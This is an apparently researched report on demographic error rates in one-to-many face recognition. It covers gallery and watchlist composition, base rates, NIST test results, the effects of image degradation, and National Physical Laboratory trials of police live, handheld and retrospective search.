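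Drozdowski and colleagues suggest that operators might balance a gallery artificially, for instance with synthetic faces. But every face added to a gallery adds a term to the sum in the formula, so synthetic men would bring men's FPIR closer to women's by giving men more false positives, without reducing women's. If the system ignored matches to synthetic faces, nobody's rate would change.

Gallery composition also affects the differences that published studies report between groups. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* repeated its main comparison after randomly cutting each group to 2,797 people, the number of Caucasian women in the data, with one enrolled photo per person. The groups stayed in the same order when ranked by *d′*, the measure of score separation, but the differences between them shrank, which means that part of the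 original gap had come from the gallery.

The number of photos per person can affect accuracy separately from the number of people. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (2022) varied both, in the training data and in the test gallery. The researchers also tested untrained networks with random settings to isolate the gallery's influence. They found that each type of imbalance had its own effect on accuracy for male and female faces, and concluded that any audit of bias must control for all of them.

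NIST deliberately uses an unbalanced gallery in its demographic tests of search algorithms because real galleries are usually unbalanced. The gallery holds 727,975 border photos of 349,746 people, so a typical person has two photos in it and a stranger has two chances of matching them. The largest group, East Asian women, has nearly nine times as many people as the smallest, West African women. NIST warns that its table of false positive rates is useful for comparing algorithms on this gallery but does not carry over to others. A police force with a different gallery could find that a different group has the highest false positive rate.

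### How often each group is searched

The number of people affected also depends on the number of searches. In NIST's note, the expected number of false positives for group *i* is *p<sub>i</sub>* × FPIR<sub>*i*</sub>, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the number of non-mated searches for people from that group. If two groups each have an FPIR of 1% and police run 1,000 such searches for one and 3,000 for the other, the expected false positives are 10 and 30.

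When a group is overrepresented both on a watchlist and among the people scanned, the two effects multiply. Suppose false matches occur only between members of the same group, at a rate of one per million comparisons in every group. A watchlist has 9,000 people from group C and 1,000 from group D, and cameras scan the same numbers of unlisted people from each group. The 81 million comparisons within C produce about 81 false alerts, while the one million within D produce about one. Group C has 81 times as many false alerts because it has nine times as many people on the list and nine times as many scanned. A one-to-one test of this model would show the same false match rate for both groups.

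Published rates don't show how many people from each group are searched. NIST notes that an unequal mix of probes in its tests affects only how precisely it can estimate each group's rate. In a deployment, the mix of probes determines how many people in each group get a false alert, and it depends on choices such as where the police park their camera vans. Sending the vans to one neighbourhood twice as often doubles the false alerts there, even if every rate in the test report stays the same.

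False matches also add up when the same person is searched repeatedly. At an FPIR of 1%, a commuter who walks past a camera 500 times a year would set off five false alerts on average. These alerts would be spread very unevenly among commuters, as in the Corsight test, because a person who resembles someone on the list still resembles them the next day.

### Why most alerts can be false

An officer who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be correct, and FPIR alone can't tell them. It gives the share of unlisted people who set off an alert. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate, meaning how many of the people who walk past are on the watchlist. With *L* listed and *U* unlisted passers-by,

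share of alerts that are correct = (*L* × TPIR) / (*L* × TPIR + *U* × FPIR)

In the earlier example, a camera with a watchlist of 10,000 people scans 10,000 unlisted passers-by. Its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is just under 1%. We now assume that some listed people also walk past, and that the camera's true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 99.5%, to match the model's false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.5%.

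| Listed people who walk past | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | About 100 | 0% |
| 1 | About 1 | About 100 | 1% |
| 10 | About 10 | About 100 | 9% |
| 100 | About 100 | About 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | About 995 | About 100 | 91% |

The model, the threshold and the watchlist are the same in every row. If ten listed people walk past, the system finds nearly all of them, but ten out of eleven alerts are wrong. Raising TPIR to 100% would barely help. Cutting FMR to one in ten million, with TPIR unchanged, would reduce the false alerts to about ten and make half of all alerts correct.

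Shortening the watchlist reduces the number of false alerts, but it does not necessarily make each alert more likely to be correct. Suppose everyone on the list has the same 0.1% chance of walking past. A list of 10,000 people then yields about 10 correct alerts and 100 false ones, and a list of 1,000 yields about one correct alert and 10 false ones. About 9% of the alerts are correct in both cases. That share rises only if the police remove the people least likely to turn up, for instance by listing only those with some connection to the area or the event.

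Grother and colleagues mention a news report about a system that compared around 21,000 spectators at each football game with a list of about 50 banned people. That makes just over a million comparisons per game. At a false match rate of one in a million, stewards could expect about one false alert per game, and at one in 100,000, about ten. If everyone on the list stayed away, every alert would be false, however accurate the model was.

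Boarding a cruise ship using face recognition is the other extreme. Few searches are non-mated, so most matches are correct. FPIR is the chance that a stowaway matches a passenger, so a high FPIR would still be a security problem, but staff would rarely see its effects.

### Algorithms that do not follow the formula

The binomial model describes software that searches by making *N* separate comparisons. According to NIST's note, most search algorithms work this way, but a significant minority do not. In 2019, Grother and colleagues found that algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks had an FPIR roughly independent of gallery size. Their false positive rates were also stable across demographic groups, and for some, including Idemia's, the differences were too small to detect. The 2022 note contrasts an algorithm from SenseTime, whose FPIR rose in proportion to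 *N*, with one from NEC, whose FPIR did not.

NIST explains that some algorithms stabilise the highest non-mated scores, which are the ones that can cross the threshold. Software could do this by subtracting the average of the second and third highest scores from the highest one. In an invented example, the top three scores in a non-mated search are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.39 for a person from group A, and 0.62, 0.60 and 0.59 for a person from group B. With the original scores, a threshold of 0.50 produces a false positive only for the person from B. After the subtraction, the result is 0.025 for both people, far below a new threshold of, say, 0.15. If the person from B is in the gallery, and the scores are 0.85 for their own photo and 0.62 and 0.60 for the next two, the result is 0.24, which is above the new threshold, so the system finds them.

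The same adjustment counteracts the effect of a larger gallery. Adding strangers raises both the highest score and the runners-up, so the gap between them changes little. If the upper tail of the scores falls off exponentially, the gap between the highest and second-highest of *N* independent scores has the same distribution for every *N*, and FPIR does not change as the gallery grows.

Such a crude rule would have drawbacks. If the gallery held a second photo of the right person under another identifier, and that photo scored 0.84, the result would drop from 0.24 to 0.12 and the system would miss that person.

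Grother and colleagues describe the gallery as a resource that search systems can use to reduce differences between groups. Verification systems lack this resource because they produce a single score with nothing to compare it to.

Grother and colleagues also say that Idemia has publicly described its method, and cite a talk that Stéphane Gentric of Idemia gave at a NIST conference in November 2018. NIST's programme for the conference lists the title only as "TBA". Elsewhere in their report, they credit the same talk with the idea of altering the cost function, the quantity that a network minimises during training, to reduce differences between groups. Such training could bring the groups' false match rates closer together, but it can be only part of the explanation, because FPIR would still rise with *N* if the software made *N* separate comparisons. An FPIR that stays flat implies some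 adjustment during the search itself.

One-to-one results cannot predict how these algorithms behave in search. Suppose an algorithm has an FPIR of 0.2% in both a gallery of 1.6 million people and one of 12 million. Dividing the FPIR by *N* gives an implied FMR of one in 800 million for the smaller gallery and one in 6 billion for the larger, and no single FMR from a verification test could match both. A large gap between groups in verification might also disappear in search, so NIST wants search tested separately. The tests need a realistic gallery, because an adjustment that relies on the other scores in a search may work less well with a watchlist of 50 people than with a database of millions.

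Grother and colleagues consider stable false positive rates especially important when few of the people searched are on the list, such as at casinos and football grounds, where false alerts can easily outnumber correct ones. Stabilising the scores does not reduce the number of wrong names in an investigative search with no threshold.

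## Test results for the same algorithms in verification and in search

The arithmetic of search implies that a gap between groups in one-to-one comparisons should also appear in search, unless the software adjusts its scores. The size of the gap in search should depend on the gallery. Much of the evidence comes from NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects, in which Grother and colleagues tested algorithms on both tasks.

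### NIST's 2019 study

The researchers ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The first three collections mostly meet official photo standards, but the border photos do not, because officers have little time and limited control over the surroundings. Mugshot records include race, but the other records give only a country of birth. For those, the researchers used only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable stand-in for race.

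False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

A hundredfold difference in false match rate (FMR) between groups can matter little in verification and a great deal in search. Suppose a model's FMR is one in a million for one group and one in 10,000 for another. If 100 impostors from each group tried to pass a border gate, probably none would get through. If police compared passers-by from each group with a watchlist of 10,000 people from the same group, about 1% of the first group and 63% of the second would trigger a false alert.

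In the application photos, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Some algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the pattern depends partly on the training images. NIST names under-representation in those images as a possible cause. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and African-American and Asian people also had elevated rates. Women had more false positives than men in every photo collection, though this gap was smaller than the one between races. Rates were also higher for children and elderly people.

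Differences found in verification usually appeared in search too. The main exceptions were the search algorithms with stable false positive rates described earlier.

Grother and colleagues expect the most accurate algorithms to have smaller demographic differences because they make far fewer errors overall. This is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the ratio between two groups' error rates can still be large when both rates are tiny.

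### NIST's current tables

NIST's verification tables, last updated in March 2025, show false matches for 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. They show false non-matches only by region of birth.

NIST measures the two kinds of error in different tests. It measures false matches on pairs of good portraits, at a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000. For false non-matches, it compares airport photos with good portraits at a stricter threshold, which gives an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000. The two figures for one algorithm therefore reflect different thresholds, and a buyer's own system may use neither.

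For search, NIST published an updated guide in December 2025. Its test uses 858,098 good application photos of 654,431 adults as probes, against the unbalanced gallery of border photos described earlier. In one example, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times as high. In a third, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. Very large gaps therefore still occurred six years after the 2019 study, but a buyer could avoid most of the gap by choosing a different algorithm.

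The gallery accounts for part of these figures. If false matches occur only between people of the same sex and region, and the software compares the searched face with each gallery image separately, dividing the FPIR ratio by the ratio of gallery sizes gives a rough estimate of the underlying gap in FMR.

| Group | FPIR relative to Eastern European women | Number enrolled relative to Eastern European women | Implied FMR ratio |
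| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East Asian women | 200 | 3.4 | About 60 |
| West African women | 19 | 0.38 | About 50 |

The gap for East Asian women looks ten times as large as the gap for West African women mostly because the gallery has different numbers of people enrolled from each group. If the groups were the same size, the two gaps would be close.

NIST also condenses each algorithm's results into summary measures. One of them divides the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean of all *n* groups' rates:

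max(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>n</sub>*) / (*r*<sub>1</sub> × … × *r<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If four groups have miss rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 16%, the geometric mean is 2% and the measure is 8. It is also 8 if every rate is a hundred times lower. The measure shows how uneven the rates are, but a reader also needs the rates themselves to judge how many people the errors affect.

### The same three models in both tasks

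NIST's tables cannot fully isolate the effect of the task because developers submit verification and search algorithms separately. NIST cautions that the one-to-one results apply to search only if the developer submitted the same underlying model to both tests. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, by Aman Bhatta of the University of Notre Dame and colleagues, avoids this problem by using the same three open-source models, ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace, for both tasks.

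The researchers used 127,317 mugshot-style photos of 26,400 people from MORPH. For verification, they compared photos in pairs. For search, they used each person's most recent photo as the probe and the older ones as the gallery. They then recorded two scores for each probe: the highest score against another photo of the same person, and the highest score against a photo of anybody else. If the second score is higher, the wrong person comes first on the candidate list, which is a rank-one error. (Bhatta and colleagues call the share of such searches the false positive identification rate, but it differs from NIST's FPIR, which covers people who are not in the gallery.)

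The table gives their results for ArcFace. A higher *d′* means that the model separates right matches from wrong ones more clearly.

| Group | False match rate at one shared threshold | *d′* in verification | *d′* in search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African-American men | Second lowest | 9.94 | 9.98 |
| Caucasian men | Lowest | 9.21 | 8.50 |
| Caucasian women | Second highest | 8.35 | 7.28 |
| African-American women | Highest | 8.40 | 6.93 |

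Caucasian men had the lowest false match rate in verification, but African-American men had the best separation in search. The reason is that the two tasks compare a wrong person's score with different things. Let *s*<sub>wrong</sub> be the score against a different person, *s*<sub>right</sub> the score against the right person, and *T* the threshold. Then

- verification produces a false match if *s*<sub>wrong</sub> ≥ *T*
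- rank-one search produces an error if the highest *s*<sub>wrong</sub> > the highest *s*<sub>right</sub>

Suppose a man from group A scores 0.80 against his own enrolled photo and 0.42 against his closest lookalike, while a man from group B scores 0.70 and 0.36. At a threshold of 0.40, verification would accept the lookalike of the man from A but not that of the man from B. In a rank-one search, the software finds both men, and the man from A has the larger margin over his lookalike (0.38 against 0.34). If a model scores everybody in a group higher, the order of that group's candidates stays the same.

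African-American men also had the highest *d′* in verification, so the model did not become better at recognising them when the task changed. The reversal appears because their higher different-person scores count against them under a shared threshold but not in a ranking.

The search results are also more about margins than actual mistakes, because the photos were so good that the models made too few rank-one errors for the researchers to compare groups by counting them. African-American men had another advantage because they averaged 6.4 photos each, compared with about four for the other groups, and more enrolled photos give the right person more chances of a high score.

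In the balanced comparison described earlier, with 2,797 people per group and one enrolled photo each, African-American men still had a higher *d′* than Caucasian men with all three models. A second measure was the distance between the lowest thousandth of right-person scores and the highest thousandth of wrong-person scores, where errors are most likely. On this measure, the two groups were almost equal with ArcFace (0.060 and 0.059), but African-American men still did better with AdaFace and MagFace. A thousandth of 2,797 people is about three, so small differences on this measure mean little.

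### The ranking of the two groups of women

African-American women had a slightly higher *d′* than Caucasian women in verification but a lower one in search. Bhatta and colleagues present this as an example of how differences between groups in search may not match those in verification. The next table shows Caucasian women's lead in *d′*, with negative numbers where they were behind.

| Model | Verification | Search, original groups | Search, equal groups |
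| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArcFace | −0.05 | +0.35 | +0.02 |
| AdaFace | −0.48 | +0.40 | −0.01 |
| MagFace | −0.01 | +0.47 | +0.22 |

Most of the reversal disappears with ArcFace and AdaFace once the groups are equal in size. Only MagFace still separates Caucasian women noticeably better. Bhatta and colleagues write that the order of the groups stayed the same after balancing, but with AdaFace the two groups of women swap places by a margin of 0.01.

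The original data contained 5,928 African-American women and 2,798 Caucasian women, so a search for an African-American woman included about twice as many potential lookalikes. Balancing the data removed more than half of those lookalikes, along with some photos of the person being searched for. For Caucasian women, it also removed photos but almost no lookalikes. With ArcFace, their *d′* fell from 7.28 to 6.84, while *d′* for African-American women fell only from 6.93 to 6.82.

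The measure based on the extreme scores doesn't settle the ranking either. With equal groups, African-American women did worst with ArcFace, and Caucasian women did worst with AdaFace and MagFace. The evidence that the two groups of women differ in search is therefore weak. The difference between the sexes is much more consistent. With equal groups, both groups of men had a *d′* at least 1.5 higher than both groups of women with every model.

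### Searches for people who are not enrolled

All these margins concern people who are in the gallery. In a search for someone who is not enrolled, every rank-one result is wrong, regardless of the person's sex or ethnicity.

In his presentation slides, Michael King, one of Bhatta's co-authors, compares his own photo with the MORPH collection, which does not include him (King, 2023). The ten highest scores range from 0.3286 to 0.3744, far below the 0.7 that he treats as a likely match, so a search with that threshold would return none of these ten strangers.

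If *m* is the share of searches for people who are enrolled, and *e* is the rank-one error rate in those searches, then

share of searches that put a wrong person first = *m* × *e* + (1 − *m*)

Suppose *e* is 0.1% for two groups, but 80% of the people police search for in the first group are enrolled, compared with 60% in the second. A wrong person then comes first in about 20% of searches for the first group and 40% for the second, even though the model is equally accurate for both. Bhatta and colleagues therefore say that nobody can compare groups' error rates in real use without knowing how often police search for people who are not enrolled.

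King expects the best algorithms to have nearly the same error rates for each demographic group in investigative searches, with caveats about the size and composition of the gallery and the number of searches. Based on the formula, the share of people enrolled may be another caveat.

### Photo quality differs between the tasks

People who use a border gate or a phone look into a camera set up for the purpose. In a retrospective police search, the probe may be a frame from a distant security camera. Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) tested models on such faces in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*. They report that surveillance searches typically match a good enrolled photo with a probe that may be only 16 to 32 pixels across. A test on good portraits can therefore show fairly well how a model performs in verification but reveal little about how it performs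 in a police search.

Techdirt's *Las Vegas Police Are Running Lots Of Low Quality Images* (2020) reports, from records that the news site Motherboard obtained, that the Las Vegas police ran 451 of their 924 searches in 2019 with images they classed as "non-suitable". Those searches still returned likely matches.

Photo quality can change which group has the most errors. In NIST's 2019 mugshot tests, African-American people had some of the lowest false negative rates, and Asian and American Indian people had higher rates. In the lower-quality border photos, false negatives were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Grother and colleagues attribute the reversal to the photos. The mugshot photographers used a standard set-up designed to photograph people of every race well, and border officers had no such set-up.

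The comparison is imperfect because African Americans in US mugshots are a different population from travellers born in Africa and the Caribbean. Still, photo quality is a plausible mechanism. NIST explains that too little light can under-expose dark skin, too much can over-expose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people from an awkward angle. These faults make people harder to match with their own photos. *Lights Camera Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) treats facial brightness as a key cause of accuracy gaps and tests three ways of controlling for it to narrow the gap between Caucasian and African-American women.

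Better photography is less likely to reduce false positives, which NIST says occur mainly because two people's faces are alike. An agency that installs better lights at its gates could therefore narrow the gap between groups in false rejections without narrowing the gap in false matches.

### Blur, low resolution and sunglasses

Bhatta and colleagues tested the effect of low-quality probes by degrading good ones while keeping the gallery photos sharp. They blurred the probes in five steps and, separately, shrank them from 224 by 224 pixels to sizes as small as 28 by 28.

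With ArcFace, the strongest blur raised the rank-one error rate above 1% for both African-American and Caucasian women. At 28 by 28 pixels, the error rate exceeded 10% for women. Accuracy stayed high when images were only mildly degraded, then fell quickly. The gap between the sexes was much larger than the gap between African-American and Caucasian people. The other two models showed the same pattern, even though their developers designed their training to account for image quality.

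In these experiments, degrading the probe lowered the scores for the right person but barely changed the best score for a wrong person. Rank-one errors increased because lookalikes then outscored the right person. This pattern doesn't hold for every image and algorithm, since Grother gives an example of a tiny face image that scored highly against a stranger.

The experiment was also easier than real use because the researchers aligned the faces before degrading them. Real software has to find the face first, and it may discard a face that is too small.

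Sunglasses can have a similar effect even when the photo looks sharp. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an app to add dark glasses to good photos of 575 Caucasian women and 575 Caucasian men. They also chose a level of blur and a low resolution (37 by 37 pixels) that lowered the right person's scores about as much as the glasses did. The table shows how many of the 575 searches for each sex put a wrong person first.

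| Change to the probe | AdaFace, women | AdaFace, men | ArcFace, women | ArcFace, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low resolution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses and blur | 26 | 9 | 21 | 5 |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 19 | 5 | 21 | 4 |

Sunglasses alone or blur alone caused almost no errors. With both together, AdaFace ranked a wrong person first in 4.5% of searches for women and 1.6% of searches for men. Each fault reduces the margin between the similarity scores of the right person and the closest lookalike, and errors begin when no margin is left. A test that varies one fault at a time can therefore make a system look safer than it is on surveillance images, which often have several faults.

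Both sexes lost about the same amount of margin, but women had more errors because their margins were smaller to begin with. A small difference in margin between groups on good photos, where neither group has any errors, can therefore become a visible difference in error rates on bad photos.

The percentages would probably be higher in a police search. The gallery contained only 1,150 people, with about 11 photos each, and a larger gallery would contain closer lookalikes. Tian and colleagues also compared real sunglasses with the app's artificial ones on another set of photos, and the real ones lowered scores more.

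Tian and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding artificial sunglasses to every gallery photo recovered 28% to 38% of the lost margin and helped men more than women. Training on more photos of people in sunglasses worked better. When such photos made up 23% of the training set, the error rate for women fell by 43% and the model identified every man correctly. When the training set included computer-generated sunglasses photos, the error rate for women fell by 57%.

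### One poor photo, different errors

When a poor photo lowers the right person's score, a system with a threshold may miss that person, while an investigative search with no threshold may rank a stranger first.

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, measured how far a threshold can fail when photo quality changes. They used ten versions of AdaFace that differed only in their random starting values, and MORPH photos of 12,926 Black men. The aim was to tell whether the person in a probe was enrolled at all. They compared three methods:

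- a fixed threshold of 0.495, chosen on good photos
- a threshold that they reset for each level of photo quality
- a rule that treats the person as enrolled only if all ten versions rank the same person first

The table gives results for a gallery with two photos per person. The first figure in each cell is the share of enrolled people the method accepted, and the second is the share of unenrolled people it rejected.

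| Probe | Fixed threshold | Reset threshold | Agreement of all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original photo | 99.8% / 99.8% | 99.8% / 99.8% | 100% / 93.9% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% / 100% | 89.5% / 89.2% | 84.2% / 96.7% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% / 100% | 64.4% / 65.1% | 33.0% / 98.4% |

At 14 by 14 pixels, the fixed threshold rejects everyone who is not enrolled, but it also misses more than 99% of those who are. Resetting the threshold to 0.322 finds more of the enrolled people but also accepts more than a third of those who are not enrolled. No threshold works well because the model has lost much of the information it needs to tell the two groups apart.

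Resetting the threshold is also unrealistic, because the researchers could choose it only by knowing who was enrolled. Even with the reset threshold, the top candidate was correct in only 66% to 84% of the accepted searches for enrolled people at the lowest resolution, across the galleries tested. When all ten versions agreed, it was correct in at least 97%.

Requiring models to agree is therefore a promising way to keep people from becoming suspects by mistake, though at the lowest resolution the rule missed two-thirds of the enrolled people in this gallery. The study tested only Black men and artificially degraded photos, so it doesn't show whether the rule would work equally well for other groups or with real surveillance images. In a gallery of millions, ten similar models might also pick the same lookalike more often.

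### Which groups lose most from poor photos

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, a 2025 experiment, tested computer-generated faces degraded in several ways. False positive rates tended to be highest for Black people, particularly Black women, and were often lowest for white men, but these gaps narrowed as the images got worse. False negative rates were higher for Asian and Black women, and those gaps widened. Turning the face away from the camera and lowering the resolution caused especially large increases in false negatives.

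Whether the wider gap in false negatives harms these women depends on the use. A search with no threshold returns a full list of similar-looking candidates even after a miss, so the harm may fall on other Asian and Black women in the gallery.

Pangelinan, King and Bowyer (2026) report in *When Probe and Gallery are Low Quality* that one-to-many search becomes less accurate and demographic disparities grow when both the probe and the enrolled photo are of low quality. In a later study of agreement between models, Pangelinan and colleagues cite this paper and two earlier ones as reporting false positive identification rates above 20% when the probe, the gallery or both are poor. Systems with near-perfect accuracy on good photos can reach such rates.

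Luevano and colleagues found that models recognised Caucasian faces most reliably and African faces least reliably in every setting they tested. Training on low-resolution images did not reduce this gap, and the settings with the best average accuracy did not spread errors more evenly between groups.

Another option is to refuse to search with a poor photo. King suggests that this may be necessary in investigations of minor crimes to prevent wrongful arrests, and Bhatta and colleagues point out that software can easily estimate blur and resolution. But a filter that checks only those two would pass a sharp photo of somebody in sunglasses.

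## One algorithm in live, handheld and retrospective police searches

Most published tests differ in their algorithms, photos and galleries, which makes it hard to tell how much the task itself matters. In his 2023 study for the National Physical Laboratory, Mansfield avoided much of this problem by running one algorithm, NEC's NeoFace, in all three kinds of British police search with the same volunteers and custody photos. The laboratory later reused this test set to evaluate a live system from another company, Corsight.

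### The volunteers and the custody photos

In July and August 2022, the 401 volunteers mixed with the crowds at five live police deployments: three on Oxford Street in London, one at Piccadilly Circus and one on Queen Street in Cardiff. Most were extras from acting agencies, and some were police cadets. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's lanyard after every walk past the cameras, so the testers knew who had been in view and when.

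The volunteers were not on the watchlist that the police were using. The testers saved the video and later ran the software on it with two galleries of their own. One held a custody-style photo of each volunteer. The other held about 180,000 real custody photos of 116,000 people, with about 30,000 photos from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men). The testers loaded both galleries to count how often the software recognised a volunteer, and only the custody photos to count false alerts. An estimated 132,000 members of the public also walked towards the cameras, but the testers discarded alerts for them because nobody knew which were correct.

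The balanced gallery helps to isolate the model's effect, because its make-up cannot explain a gap between Black and white volunteers. The testers compared each group with about 60,000 photos of people of its own ethnicity. To estimate the false alert rate for a real watchlist, which is much shorter, they scaled the result down in proportion to the number of photos.

For handheld and retrospective searches, which use still images, the testers collected custody-style portraits, phone pictures, selfies and ordinary camera shots of the volunteers. If a photo was blurred or the person's eyes were shut, the photographer usually retook it.

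### NeoFace in the three uses

| | Retrospective | Operator-initiated | Live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches | About 4,000 still photos | About 1,140 phone photos | About 4,000 passes on video |
| Output | 200 candidates, no threshold | 6 candidates, no threshold | One candidate, if it scores at least 0.60 |
| Right person found | 100%, always ranked first | 100%, always ranked first | 89% |
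| False positives | Full list for anyone not enrolled | Full list for anyone not enrolled | 0.30% of passes |

The live false positive rate comes from the full gallery of 178,000 photos. Scaled down, it is about one false alert in 6,000 passes for a watchlist of 10,000 and about one in 60,000 for a watchlist of 1,000.

The matching algorithm was the same throughout, so live search missed people because of the threshold and the conditions on the street. When more than 70 people a minute walked towards the cameras, the software recognised 85% of the volunteers who passed. In thinner crowds it recognised 91%. On the busiest day, it recognised 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people hid the shorter ones from the cameras. Short people were therefore at a disadvantage in live search that they would not have in a search with a portrait. (For somebody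 the police want to arrest, of course, it is an advantage.)

Crowding also makes the age results hard to interpret. The software recognised volunteers aged 20 or under only 84% of the time, but most of them were cadets who came on the busiest day.

Black women had the lowest recognition rate of any group defined by sex and ethnicity, at 83%, compared with 90% for everyone else. Mansfield judged the difference not statistically significant because its p-value, 0.051, was just above his cut-off of 0.05. If the software treated the groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in 20. The result is weak evidence of equality, but it is also weak evidence of a difference, since he ran many such comparisons and one of them was likely to come close to the cut-off. When the National Physical Laboratory ran Corsight's algorithm on the same video, Black women's rate was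 88%, close to the overall 89%.

### Who set off the false alerts

At NeoFace's default threshold of 0.60, four Asian and three Black volunteers set off false alerts. None of the seven was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the passes. Mansfield again found no statistically significant imbalance, but by a rough calculation, if ethnicity made no difference, seven people would include nobody white only about 1.5% of the time (0.55<sup>7</sup>). Choosing this comparison after seeing the result exaggerates its strength, but the data at this threshold do not settle whether ethnicity affects false alerts.

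At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 volunteers, 22 of whom were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the passes.

The pattern is nearly the same in the retrospective data. Seventeen volunteers had at least one photo that scored 0.56 or more against a stranger's custody photo, and 11 of them were Black.

| Group | Share of live passes | Falsely matched in live search | Share of retrospective searches | High score against a stranger in retrospective search |
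| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 26% | 8 | 28% | 4 |
| Black | 29% | 22 | 26% | 11 |
| White | 45% | 3 | 46% | 2 |
| All | 100% | 33 | 100% | 17 |

If ethnicity made no difference, the chance of 11 or more of the 17 being Black would be well below 1%. The same volunteers took part in both tests, so the two sets of results are not independent. They still show that the tendency comes from the model and does not depend on video or crowds.

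### Why retrospective search passed as equal

Mansfield nevertheless concluded that retrospective and operator-initiated search performed equitably, because the software found every enrolled volunteer and the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was therefore 100% for every group. He limited this finding to TPIR, but Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) shortened it for police readers to "no demographic performance variation" in either use.

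The shorter version is wrong because it includes people who are not enrolled. Without a threshold, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for these people is always 100%, so it cannot reveal a difference between groups. Their scores did differ, and were higher for Black volunteers.

Even if the list has the same length for everyone, those scores matter if they affect what officers do with the list. A stranger who scores 0.62 probably looks more like the person in the probe than one who scores 0.45, and an officer may find the first harder to rule out. If so, searches for Black people would more often show an officer a convincing lookalike, and the person at risk of being misidentified would usually be another Black person whose photo is in the gallery. Mansfield's test did not include officers' decisions, so it provides no evidence on how often this happens.

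A threshold would also turn the difference in scores into a difference in false positives, unless the police set it high enough to exclude nearly all strangers. Mansfield calculates that a threshold of 0.66 would have done that in operator-initiated search. The software would still have found the right person for all but five of the phone photos. In four of those five, reflections in the person's glasses hid part of the face, and an officer on the street could take another picture. For volunteers who were not enrolled, the software would have returned an empty list instead of six strangers, except for a pair of identical twins.

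This matters more as handheld searches spread. The mayor has disclosed a trial of handheld face recognition in London (London Assembly, 2026). On 26 February 2026, the Metropolitan Police still said on its website that it did not use operator-initiated search.

The perfect TPIR came from volunteers whose gallery photos were at most a day or two older than their probes, whereas a real custody photo may be years old. Mansfield cautions that the algorithm might do less well on poorer images. Because every group scored 100%, the test cannot show which group would fail first on harder images. The number of volunteers also limits what the test can rule out. If none of 60 Black women has a problem, up to 5% of all Black women could still have it (at 95% confidence).

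Mansfield called the demographic findings "very similar" across the three uses. He suggested that police could use the retrospective software to check a watchlist for unequal false alerts before a live deployment. This check would work only if the same people tend to resemble strangers in both uses.

### One threshold, two watchlists

Mansfield tried a version of this check by using the scores from the retrospective searches to estimate FPIR for two imaginary watchlists. One had 10,000 photos, with the same mix of people as Metropolitan Police arrests, and the other had 1,000, with the same mix as South Wales Police arrests. The table gives his estimates at a threshold of 0.56.

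| Person walking past | Metropolitan Police list | South Wales list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asian woman | Below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 86,000 |
| Asian man | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| Black woman | 1 in 920 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Black man | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 84,000 |
| White woman | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| White man | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 32,000 |

With the same algorithm and threshold, Black women have the highest estimated rate with the London list and one of the lowest with the South Wales list, where white men have the highest. The watchlist imbalance effect described earlier probably explains this, since a Black woman has few lookalikes on a list with few Black women. The South Wales ranking is uncertain, however, because only two white volunteers had any score this high.

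### Corsight at a threshold of 50

The National Physical Laboratory published its test of Corsight's Apollo 4 in March 2026. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised 89% of enrolled volunteers, the same as NEC's NeoFace at 0.60. The two products use different scoring scales. With a watchlist of 18,000, Apollo 4's estimated false alert rate at 55 was about one in 5,700.

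The laboratory had also revised its definition of equitable performance. In 2023, Mansfield accepted a system if results did not vary between groups, or if the variation was either not statistically significant or inconsequential in use. The 2026 version merges these conditions into a single requirement that any statistically significant variation be inconsequential for the people affected. For live search, the laboratory judges consequence using a limit from the College of Policing, which sets professional guidance for police in England and Wales. The college suggests that FPIR should be below one in 1,000 in most operations. A statistically significant difference therefore counts against a system if the worst-affected group's FPIR exceeds that limit.

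At a threshold of 50, the differences in false alerts were statistically significant, and Black women had the highest rate. This result depended on the length of the watchlist.

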